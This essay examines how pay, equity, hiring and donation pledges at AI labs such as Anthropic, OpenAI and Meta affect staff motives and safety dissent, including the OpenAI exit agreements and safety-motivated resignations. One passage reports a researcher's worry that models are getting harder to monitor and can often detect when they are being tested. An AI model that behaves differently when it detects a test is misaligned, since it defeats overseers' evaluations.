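Zeki's ratios partly measure growth. Suppose two labs have 1,000 researchers each and both lose 50 in a year. If one hires 1,100 people and the other 150, their ratios are 22 and 3, even though both kept the same share of their staff.

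SignalFire's figures on moves between labs are more informative. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic's growth explains some of this, since a lab with more vacancies hires more people, and SignalFire points out that DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff to lose. But vacancies alone can't easily explain the eightfold difference. Many engineers evidently preferred Anthropic, though its shares may have been the reason.

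### The recruits a year later

Some of Meta's recruits left soon after joining. In August 2025, Meta confirmed that Ethan Knight had left its core superintelligence team within weeks of joining, according to The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025). Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal left the wider organisation. The Financial Times reported that Shengjia Zhao, one of the original developers of ChatGPT, had threatened to leave too. A year later, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that several prized recruits had quickly left, some for OpenAI.

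The early departures from Meta's new group are thin evidence that people who move for money leave sooner. Business Insider found at least eight, and TipRanks, summarising its report, says that most were people who had worked at Meta for years. Turnover at Meta was also high before the offers. If 36% of all its new employees leave within two years, as SignalFire's figures imply, we should expect about 18 of 50 highly paid recruits to do so even if the money made no difference. Journalists also write more about recruits who leave than about those who stay. To find out whether the money matters, someone would have to follow every recruit and compare them with similar researchers who joined Meta on ordinary pay.

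A recruit who leaves within weeks may care less about money than one who stays. If Bosworth was right that the packages weren't sign-on bonuses, people who left that early probably gave up most of what Meta promised them. They may have disliked the work or the management, or missed their old colleagues. Recruits who stay four years and collect everything fit the mercenary label better, but they would look loyal in SignalFire's figures.

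Andrew Tulloch's career shows how hard these labels are to apply. He had worked at Meta for 11 years before going to OpenAI and then co-founding a startup, Thinking Machines Lab. Meta offered him a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion with top bonuses and a strong share price, and he refused. *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (凤凰网科技, 2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that he joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum. In September 2026 he announced that he was leaving. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had delayed leaving until Meta successfully launched its Muse models and assistant.

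Meta can still recruit from its rivals. In August 2026 Luke Metz joined its superintelligence group from OpenAI, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*. Zeki found that 21% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August went to Meta, compared with 25% who went to Anthropic.

By then, researchers could also have financial reasons to leave Meta. Axios reports that some wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public, and that Amodei had begun to worry about new staff joining Anthropic for the pay.

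## Anthropic's hiring from 2021 to its 2026 stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees who were worried about AI founded Anthropic in 2021. When it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026, it had more than 5,000 employees, nearly all of them millionaires on paper. The company changed as its pay and size grew, but the effects of the money are hard to separate from those of growth, because the shares rose in value while the company was hiring thousands of people and becoming famous.

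### From the safety community to 5,000 staff

Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product, and most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Many also came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good.

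Recruiting from that community was a good way to screen out people interested only in money, because someone who had worked on AI safety when few employers paid for it had probably given up a better-paid career. Similar experience is weaker evidence of motives other than money for someone who entered the field in 2026, when safety roles at the labs paid over $300,000.

Anthropic had 85 employees at the start of 2023 and 300 later that year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*. In November 2024, Amodei said the company had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then deliberately slowed hiring to maintain quality. Contrary Research quotes him as saying the company had focused on senior people from top companies and "theoretical physicists who learn fast", which are criteria based on ability rather than concern about AI.

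Press reports of Anthropic's headcount in 2026 conflict. Fortune gave 2,500 in June and Fore gave more than 2,500 in August, while NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) gave 5,300 in November. The company's revenue suggests that the higher figure is right and that 2,500 was probably out of date. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts revenue at $6.6 million per employee at the end of September. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so even nine months of revenue implies about 5,000 employees.

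If Anthropic had 950 employees in late 2024 and 5,300 at its listing, at least four-fifths of its staff at the listing had joined in the previous two years. The early employees took a risk by joining a startup with no product. Most of the later ones joined a company that investors already valued at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, so they had much better reason to expect the job to make them rich.

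Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). NPR reports an estimate that employees together hold $232 billion of equity. That averages about $44 million each if the estimate leaves out the founders, and roughly $15 million if it includes them. The shares are very unevenly spread, so few people own the average amount. *Anthropic IPO leaves 5,100 employees as paper millionaires* (Firoz, 2026) reports that about 600 employees hold more than $100 million each.

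### What Amodei is said to worry about

In August 2026 Axios reported that Amodei worries about people joining for the money, attributing this to one unnamed person "familiar" with the matter. Three weeks later Axios' *Scoop* made a similar claim, again from one unnamed source, who may be the same person. Fore then repeated Axios' reporting. All three articles may go back to a single conversation, so they may not be independent evidence.

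Amodei said on a podcast in February that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the company's culture is good, but Fortune's account of the podcast doesn't mention greedy recruits. The reported worry about them is plausible, since Anthropic probably pays more than many of its applicants could earn elsewhere. But even if the source is right about what Amodei fears, we still don't know how many of his employees came for the money.

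### The culture interview

Anthropic gives every candidate a culture interview, its main test of their motives. Axios's description of the interview comes mostly from unnamed applicants and former employees.

The company nominates an employee to conduct the interview and suggests questions, but the interviewer doesn't have to follow a complete script. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if a safety decision sent the stock to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that could reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers word it differently. Candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it.

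A successful candidate then gets a fixed offer, under the same no-negotiation policy that Anthropic kept to when Meta tried to hire its staff.

People disagree about when Anthropic started asking the question about the stock. Two former employees told Axios that it wasn't previously part of the interview, while Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview "since day one". They can both be right if the company added the question to an existing interview. Posts on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, indicate that candidates were getting the question in 2025. Anthropic was therefore using it well before the August 2026 reports and can't have introduced it in response to the final run-up to the listing.

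### How easy the right answer is to fake

A screening question works only if unsuitable candidates find it harder to pass than suitable ones do. Anyone can easily pass the question about the stock, because the right answer is obvious. Anthropic's careers page says that "the mission is what we're all here for" and uses the word "mission" six times in its overview of the interview process. A candidate who wants the shares can read that page and say that safety matters more.

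Fore reports that some candidates also spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Aline Lerner, who founded an interview preparation company, told Bloomberg that spending a few thousand dollars makes sense if it raises your salary by $200,000. At those prices, coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of an offer by two percentage points, even without counting equity. Much of this coaching consists of practice interviews with engineers, so it may be mainly technical, but a candidate who can afford it can easily rehearse an answer about safety too.

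Candidates can rehearse what they say about the mission, but accepting lower pay is much harder to fake. If Anthropic paid $100,000 a year less than OpenAI for the same job, including equity, someone who cared only about money would lose $100,000 a year by choosing Anthropic. A low salary alone is weaker evidence of commitment, because the candidate may expect the shares to make up for it.

The table shows how much difference faking could make. In this invented example, 100 able candidates reach the culture interview, and half are committed to safety.

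| | Committed candidates who pass | Others who pass | Committed share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody prepares | 45 | 25 | 64% |
| The others learn the right answer | 45 | 43 | 51% |
| Interviewers also reject some honest doubts | 35 | 43 | 45% |

In the last row, the interview does more harm than letting everyone through. This could happen if committed people are more candid than the others. The candidate on Blind who admitted that they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero wrote that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". One anonymous post can't show how Anthropic scores such answers, but rejecting the candidate for this one would be a mistake. The question was about how they would feel. A liar could easily say that they wouldn't mind, and someone who would be miserable about losing a fortune could still support the decision that caused the loss.

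### Why ask anyway

The interview probably works better than this example suggests, because it includes more than one question. Candidates can easily state an opinion about a hypothetical crash, but they would find it harder to invent a convincing story about a real moral problem and answer follow-up questions about it. An interviewer who can depart from the script can ask what the candidate did next, who disagreed with them and what they lost as a result.

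Candidates also learn from the question, before they join, that Anthropic might give up a profitable model for safety reasons. Someone who would be furious about that may decide to go elsewhere, and if they do join, they have less reason to feel cheated later. BRAC made a similar change in Uganda when it started telling candidates more about volunteering and less about the money.

An interview also takes little effort, while a pay cut would drive away able people, including committed ones with families to support or debts to repay. Even a weak test is worth using if it does better than chance, provided managers don't take a pass as proof of commitment. Anthropic could check its test by keeping the interviewers' scores and seeing, years later, whether employees who scored higher were more likely to raise safety concerns or support costly delays.

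Anthropic has some record of choosing safety over a sale, but it has done nothing close to letting its stock go to zero. According to Axios, it refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its technology, which lost it government contracts, and it limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity, because of safety concerns. Both decisions may have helped the company commercially, however. After the dispute with the military, its Claude app reached the top of the American app store charts.

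### Should a mission-led company pay less?

Anthropic's advertised base salaries for research are at least as high as OpenAI's for similar work. This seems to conflict with the model from the Zambian study, which implies that if people want to work at Anthropic because of its mission, it should be able to hire them for less than its rivals pay.

One possible reason is that the company wants people who are both very able and worried about AI, and they are scarce enough to command higher pay. They may also be worth more to the company, because a lot of research and engineering is hard to measure. An employee who cares about the result will fix a problem that their manager would never have noticed, while one who cares about promotion may work on whatever the manager can see. This can't explain very much, though, since almost everyone at a frontier lab is already highly motivated.

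Growth is a better explanation than either point for why a scarce, committed person would refuse a lower offer. Imagine 1,000 qualified engineers who could each earn $500,000 at a rival. Because of the mission, 100 of them would work for Anthropic for $300,000, and another 200 would for $400,000. The remaining 700 see no difference between the companies and want $500,000. If Anthropic needs only 100 people, it can pay $300,000. If it needs 600, it has to pay $500,000. Because it gives everyone at the same level the same pay, the 100 most committed people then get $200,000 more than they would have accepted.

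A small company can pay less because of its mission, but one that is hiring thousands of people mostly can't. The larger company could try to pay each person the least they would accept, but then committed candidates would earn less than their colleagues for the same work and would soon learn to hide how much they cared.

SpaceX is a poor example of a company that pays people less because they believe in its mission, though it is a popular example of one whose staff put up with hard conditions for that reason. Fore reports that thousands of its current and former employees became millionaires when it listed, and that roughly 400 had stakes worth more than $100 million. Staff who had accepted modest salaries there may have been motivated by the prospect of their shares rising in value as well as by the mission.

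There is also a moral argument against asking committed people to accept lower pay. For someone who gives away most of their income, a pay cut would reduce what they can give and might lead them to choose a richer employer. Low pay is therefore a poor test of commitment for such donors, and Anthropic has many of them.

### Giving the money away

The founders were interested in charity before they had any money. Jared Kaplan, now the chief science officer, recalls sharing a car with Amodei when they were doctoral students and discussing which causes could do the most good. Pollard (2026) reports this memory in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, along with Kaplan's joke about how much "largesse" they had to hand out at the time.

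All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity in Anthropic. Each owns about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price, their pledges total $112 billion.

The pledges aren't legally binding. The company's filing describes them as voluntary and revocable, and the founders haven't decided when they will give the money or who will get it. By the end of September, Amodei had put 4.6 million shares, about 2% of those listed under his name, into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts where the donor gives up ownership immediately and recommends grants later. Most of what was promised has not yet been given, though he may have given in other ways too, and founders can't be expected to give away most of a fortune before they can sell it.

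Even if the founders keep their word, the pledge is weak evidence that they would sacrifice their comfort for the mission. A founder with $20 billion who gives away 80% still has $4 billion. Founders can also keep power, since a founder can give away up to 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is used (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

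About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its equity donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share pledged by a longer-serving employee and one for every share pledged by a newer employee. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which the company would match with another $53 billion. If those figures are right and the company matches every pledge, about two-thirds of the pledged stock came from employees who qualify for the higher match. Weinberg pointed out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic's other shareholders bear part of the cost.

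Taking part is better evidence of generosity than an interview answer because the employee gives up money, but the match lowers the cost of each dollar that reaches charity. Leaving taxes aside, an employee who gives up $1 million of shares under the higher match sends $4 million to charity. That is worth doing for anyone who values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents of their own. Under the lower match, the threshold is 50 cents. A newer employee, who gets the lower match, therefore shows more generosity by taking part than an earlier hire who pledges the same proportion, assuming they are equally well off.

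The donation match may also affect who joins, because only people who want to give can benefit from it. If Anthropic offered $100,000 less in salary and spent the money on matching, the job would become less attractive to someone who wanted to keep all their pay and could become more attractive to someone generous. This would screen for generosity without making generous people worse off by their own standards. It wouldn't screen for concern about AI, since someone who cares only about animal welfare or global poverty could use the match just as well.

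### Whether pledged shares still bias judgement

Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that the employees' large stakes could influence their decisions about safety. Pledging to give the money away seems to reduce this risk, because employees who do so don't stand to lose it themselves.

But the founders can still care a great deal about the share price. Suppose delaying a dangerous model cut the price by 10% from its level at the listing. A founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $2 billion, of which they would have kept $400 million and given $1.6 billion to charity. The pledge makes the personal loss much smaller, but a founder who sincerely wants to help the poor will regret the other $1.6 billion too.

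With matching, a pledge can make the share price matter more to an employee. Suppose someone with $10 million of shares pledges half of them under the higher match, so that charities will get $20 million. Before the pledge, a 10% fall in the share price would have cost the employee $1 million. Now it would cost them $500,000 and their charities $2 million. If they value a dollar for charity at half a dollar of their own, that is as bad for them as losing $1.5 million. The share price also matters more to anyone else for whom the match made the pledge worthwhile, because they exchanged shares for a donation they value more, and both rise and fall with the share price.

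Canelakes calculates that the combined value of the employees' pledges, the company's match and a separate charitable fund that holds 5% of Anthropic's shares fell from $156 billion at $95 a share to $144 billion two trading days later, when the price was $87.64. The company may add another 2% of its shares to that fund each time its value rises by half above a set baseline. An employee who hopes this money will save lives has an unselfish reason to want Anthropic to grow, and might find that reason easier to justify to themselves than greed.

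Wanting money for charity doesn't determine how an employee will decide whether a model is safe to release. Someone who thinks a model could kill everyone shouldn't release it to raise money for malaria nets, and much of the giving may go to AI safety. No one has compared the safety judgements of employees who pledged their shares with those of similar employees who didn't.

If employees sold their shares, their wealth would no longer depend on the share price, whether or not they planned to donate. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. But Pollard reports that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so until then their wealth, and any gifts they plan to make from those shares, will still depend on the price.

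Anthropic's own rules treat financial interest as a problem for safety decisions. Anthropic says in its registration filing that the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to appoint a majority of the board, should be "financially disinterested". The filing also creates a class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares pay nothing but carry votes on limited matters.

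This makes the motives of ordinary employees unusually important. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Tallarita describes a scenario in which the trustees want to hold back an advanced model for a few months of extra tests, and the founders and employees join forces to take away their control. The employees couldn't dissolve the trust alone, because all seven founders would have to agree. But if the founders wanted to dissolve it, they would need the votes of employees who might have a lot of money at stake.

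Amodei addressed the pressure on the day of the listing, saying that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that the listing made the company financially stronger and so better able to do the right thing. He may be right that a company with plenty of cash can afford a delay, but its employees' shares would still lose value if investors disliked the delay.

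### A weaker safety culture?

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. A company spokesperson replied that Anthropic has tried to show that a company can both build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and said "we remain true to our vision" of putting safety and humans at the center.

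The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because the former employees described what the company is like inside and the spokesperson described its aims. Neither account includes figures. Five unnamed people are a small sample of a company this size, and those who left may be more critical than those who stayed, although they are also freer to speak.

Growth could have weakened the culture even without higher pay. Suppose 90% of the first 300 employees came from the safety community, but only 20% of the next 5,000 did. The community's share of the staff would fall from 90% to 24%, even as its members at the company rose from 270 to 1,270. The company could then do far more safety research than before and still feel much less like a safety organisation to its earliest employees. The number of committed people matters most for the research, while their share of the staff matters more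 for what colleagues treat as normal and how an employee vote would turn out.

Anthropic may also find it harder to recruit from the community that supplied its early staff. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, including Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned in September. The protesters wanted a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones autonomously. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, such development is the core of Anthropic's business plan.

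If that view spreads, the people most worried about AI will think a job at Anthropic does less good, or does harm, and fewer of them will apply. The high-pay leaflets in Uganda had a similar effect on committed women. Higher pay wouldn't win back someone who thinks the company is dangerous, but it would still attract people who had never worried about that.

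## Giving up equity to leave: OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in 2026

Some people decide that their lab is dangerous only after joining it, when much of their wealth may be in its equity. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety and risked equity he had already earned by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over safety in September 2026, two months before he would have owned any of his shares, and so gave them up.

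### How equity holds people

Equity affects an employee differently depending on whether it has vested and whether they have sold it.

| | Does resigning forfeit it? | Does a lower share price hurt the holder? |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested shares | Yes | Yes, if they stay until the shares vest |
| Vested shares they still hold | Normally no | Yes |
| Shares they have sold | No | No |

Only unvested shares cause lock-in. Someone with vested shares can leave, but still has a financial reason not to hurt the company, even years later.

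People sometimes act against that reason. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of shares that he can't sell until the company has listed on the stock market and a lock-up, a period when insiders may not sell, has ended. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, reports that by the morning after he left, Ho had posted that frontier labs were overvalued and urged former colleagues to sell shares when they could. The shares were a large part of his wealth, and he said he was worried about them. But his complaint was about the labs' finances, and he was starting a company to sell them training data, so he wasn't risking his career in the way a safety critic might.

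### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in profit participation units, which work much like shares. Many employees' units were worth more than their salary, but staff could sell them only in tender offers that the company arranged. The papers they signed on joining required them to sign a general release within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI could cancel their units, including vested ones.

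In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement that banned them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed, according to the passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox found that the clause about cancelling equity dated from 2019, and that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. An employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

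Under these terms, employees could resign and keep all their equity if they signed the agreement, but they could lose equity for criticizing the company. This also made the silence of former employees hard to interpret, because someone who left quietly might have had no complaints or might have signed.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He refused to sign the agreement because he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he didn't yet know what he would say.

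He estimated that the units he was giving up made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He said that the family was doing fine and that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. Even after he refused, the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still limited what he could say.

The day after Vox's first report, Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it. He also said the company had already been fixing its exit paperwork for about a month. Vox then published incorporation documents from April 2023, signed by Altman, that contained similar powers over equity. His signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse, but it doesn't prove that he lied, because he could have signed the documents without reading every clause.

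On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI also released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. According to Quartz, the exception was agreements in which both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

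By OpenAI's own account, Kokotajlo didn't lose his vested units. But he couldn't have known that when he refused to sign, so he still took a serious risk. A threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out. Someone with $2 million of vested units who sees a 10% chance of losing them faces an expected loss of $200,000 for refusing to sign, which is a lot to pay for the right to make a complaint that might change nothing. Because OpenAI controlled tender offers, it could also threaten to keep former employees from selling their units, which would leave those units worth little to them.

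In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise an open letter from current and former lab employees who wanted more protection for critics. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that his only specific complaint in the accompanying news story was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. Platformer suggests that other agreements kept the group from saying more. The threat of losing equity is therefore only one barrier to dissent, and removing it may do little for someone whose best evidence is confidential.

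### Paying people who refuse

After Kokotajlo's refusal, some people in AI safety suggested donors repay part of his loss, partly to encourage others to do the same. Another proposal was to fund a lawsuit, since a ruling that companies can't cancel vested equity would protect every former employee.

Either approach would reduce how much money people lose by refusing, which would make a refusal weaker evidence of sincerity. If everyone knows that a donor will replace the money, refusing shows little about how much the person cares. The trade still seems worthwhile, because the public learns more from ten former employees who can speak freely than from one who has proved their sincerity by risking most of their savings.

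Refusing to sign can also help a person's career. Some people in the field argued that anyone who had promised not to criticise a major lab shouldn't lead a safety organisation or work on policy. Someone who wanted such a job had a selfish reason to refuse, though it probably didn't justify giving up most of their family's wealth.

### The Superalignment departures

Kokotajlo was one of many safety staff to leave OpenAI around that time. The company's Superalignment team worked on keeping AI much more capable than people aligned with human goals. Its leaders, Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. In a statement reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

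The Decoder counted at least seven departures among OpenAI's AGI safety staff between November 2023 and May 2024. Five of them resigned, including Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo. OpenAI dismissed the other two, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, so their exits aren't evidence that they were willing to give up equity. Fortune (2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left by August, and named eight more people who had gone, including the co-founder John Schulman.

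Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and his figure is an estimate. SignalFire's figures imply that about a third of OpenAI's new staff left within two years, so if his estimate is roughly right, the people it covers left much faster than other employees. Equity didn't stop everyone who was worried about safety from leaving, but we can't tell how many it did stop.

We also can't tell from the departures how much money people were willing to lose. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, which also pays in equity. Anyone who made that move in 2024 gave up unvested OpenAI units but received Anthropic shares that have since risen greatly in value, so they may have ended up richer. They couldn't have counted on that, but moving to another frontier lab is still a much smaller sacrifice than leaving the industry.

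### Coxon's resignation

Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and resigned after four months. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and called on other staff to rethink their work. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners while models were getting harder to monitor and could often detect tests.

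Anthropic employees must stay for six months before any of their equity vests, so Coxon left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. He still had his OpenAI equity.

Nobody has published the size of his grant. If it was $4 million over four years, with the first eighth vesting after six months, he would have received $500,000 of shares by waiting two more months, or $250,000 a month on top of his salary. The shares would also have vested shortly before Anthropic's listing. Someone who wanted to leave but cared mostly about money would have waited.

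Coxon could have waited two more months and given the money to charity, but he would have spent that time on work he thought was dangerous and then criticised the industry as an Anthropic shareholder. His decision makes sense if he thought speaking sooner and having no stake in the company were worth more than the donation.

### What the sacrifices told other people

| | Kokotajlo | Coxon |
|---|---|---|
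| Equity at stake | Vested OpenAI units, at least 85% of family wealth | Unvested Anthropic shares of unknown value |
| How he could have kept it | By promising not to criticise OpenAI | By staying two months for the first part, longer for the rest |
| What happened to it | OpenAI said it would not cancel the units | He lost it |

Kokotajlo's choice to risk his OpenAI equity for the freedom to speak is probably stronger evidence of commitment than Coxon's choice to give up Anthropic shares by leaving early, because Kokotajlo had already earned his units and they were most of what his family owned. Coxon's loss was certain, but he had never owned the shares, and his OpenAI equity may have made it easier to do without them.

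That equity also gave Coxon a financial interest in how people reacted to his warning. It was mostly a reason to keep quiet, because he criticised both companies and an industry-wide slowdown would presumably hurt OpenAI's shares too. OpenAI might have gained if the warning had damaged only Anthropic.

A sacrifice shows that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. Coxon acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. Gizmodo reports that Evan Hubinger, a leader in Anthropic's alignment division, publicly agreed with him that the company's staff earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Coxon's resignation therefore added little evidence about the danger, but it did show that someone who had seen the work at both companies thought he could do more good outside.

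Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's warning spread when so many earlier ones hadn't. Coxon's decision to give up his shares can't be the main reason, because his post was already extremely popular when Axios reported it. But the news may have made him harder to dismiss. Axios contrasted him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. Those researchers may have been just as sincere, but outsiders had less evidence of their sincerity.

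### The price of a safety delay

Equity can also affect people who have no plans to leave. Suppose an employee has $3 million of shares and thinks the company should delay a model for safety reasons, which would cut its value by 30%. If they keep the shares, the delay costs them $900,000. The table shows variations on this example, leaving out taxes and any matching of donations.

| The employee's situation | Cost to the employee | Cost to charities |
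|---|---|---|
| Keeps all $3 million and stays until it vests | $900,000 | $0 |
| Sold $2 million of it before the delay | $300,000 | $0 |
| Has pledged half to charity | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Has pledged 80% to charity | $180,000 | $720,000 |
| Half has vested, and they are about to resign | $450,000 | $0 |
| None has vested, and they are about to resign | $0 | $0 |

Someone about to resign with no vested shares, as Coxon was at Anthropic, loses nothing from the delay because they will forfeit the whole $3 million anyway. They can give the most disinterested advice about a delay, but they will soon leave the company. Pledging shares to charities, as Anthropic's founders have done, only moves part of the cost of a delay to those charities.

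One employee rarely decides whether a model is delayed. If speaking up raises the chance of a delay by one percentage point, the expected loss from the lower share price is 1% of $900,000, or $9,000. The risk of losing their job could matter far more. If half their shares are unvested and there is a 10% chance that the company will dismiss them for objecting, the expected loss grows by $150,000. For an ordinary employee, unvested equity is therefore a stronger reason to keep quiet than the share price. The share price matters much more to a chief executive who can order the delay.

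A delay can also be good for shareholders. If releasing the model has a 40% chance of causing a disaster that makes the shares worthless, and the delay would prevent it, then $3 million of shares has an expected value of $1.8 million without the delay and $2.1 million with it. In this example, the delay is in the employee's financial interest whenever the risk is above 30%. But investors bear only part of the harm. A 5% chance of killing millions of people would be an excellent reason for a delay, but it wouldn't justify a 30% loss to someone who looked only at their shares.

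### Selling shares to pay for independence

Equity that kept an employee at a lab can help them leave once they have sold it. If the person in the example sold all $3 million and paid a third in tax, the remaining $2 million would cover spending of $150,000 a year for about 13 years, even without investment returns. They could work for a small nonprofit or spend years criticising their old employer without needing anyone's permission or funding.

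Company share sales let staff sell vested shares before a listing. Anthropic's sale in February 2026 was open to former as well as current employees and could have totalled $5 billion to $6 billion, according to TechBriefly (2026). When former employees can take part, staff don't have to stay at the company to turn their shares into money.

A lab that wanted honest disagreement could let shares vest often and hold regular sales open to everyone. Staff would then have less to lose by objecting or resigning. But they could also more easily join a rival or retire early, and the lab might lose safety researchers it badly needs. The lab could offer them new unvested shares to stay, but that would bring back the lock-in.

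High pay therefore makes dissent harder while employees are waiting for their equity and easier after they have sold it, if they still want to object by then. Someone who spends four years avoiding trouble so that they can speak freely later may come to agree with the company or get used to keeping quiet. No study has followed lab employees before and after they sold their shares to see how often this happens.

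### Since Anthropic's listing

When Anthropic listed on 19 November, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that its newly rich staff would leave. There is little sign of that so far. Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) presents one case as a loss of talent just after the listing, but the evidence is thin. An engineer on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had announced that he was leaving but didn't name his next employer, and an X account that tracks such moves later claimed that he was going to OpenAI. He worked on a product, and nothing in the report connects his departure with safety or the listing.

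Two weeks is too short to expect many departures. Many employees also can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. Someone with $3 million of vested shares who sold the 10% allowed on the first day would have $300,000 before tax and $2.7 million still in shares. If a safety delay then cut the share price by 30%, they would lose $810,000.

A lock-up doesn't force anyone to stay, because employees can resign and keep their vested shares, as Ho did at OpenAI. But it delays the money that would make resigning comfortable, and it gives current and former employees a reason to avoid hurting the share price until they can sell.

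Anthropic's share price has fallen sharply even without a safety delay. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the shares opened at $111.50 and ended their second day of trading at $88.30, reducing a $3 million holding to about $2.4 million. Nolan reports that by 28 November the company's value had fallen from $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day to closer to $1 trillion. MarketWatch warns that the price could fall further when the lock-up ends and insiders sell. Pau reports in *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* that employees of Cerebras, an AI chip maker, who kept their shares also saw them drop sharply in the six months after its listing.

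When a company's share price falls, employees have less financial reason to stay, because their unvested shares are worth less compared with a rival's offer. More people may leave Anthropic in 2027, but the number of resignations won't show whether they left because they had sold their shares, because their remaining shares had lost value, or because they objected to what the company was doing.

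## METR and government institutes: competing with lab pay

Safety researchers who don't want their savings to depend on a lab's share price can work for a nonprofit or a government institute. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, and its base salaries now roughly match the labs'. The British government's AI Security Institute does similar work for much lower pay. Both compete with the labs for the same few people. The field has argued for years about whether mission-driven employers should pay well.

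### METR's salaries

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR because she thought the industry needed evaluators who didn't work for an AI company. METR had about 20 staff in November 2024, when it advertised for its first full-time recruiter (*Technical Recruiter*). By August 2026 it had 35, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article.

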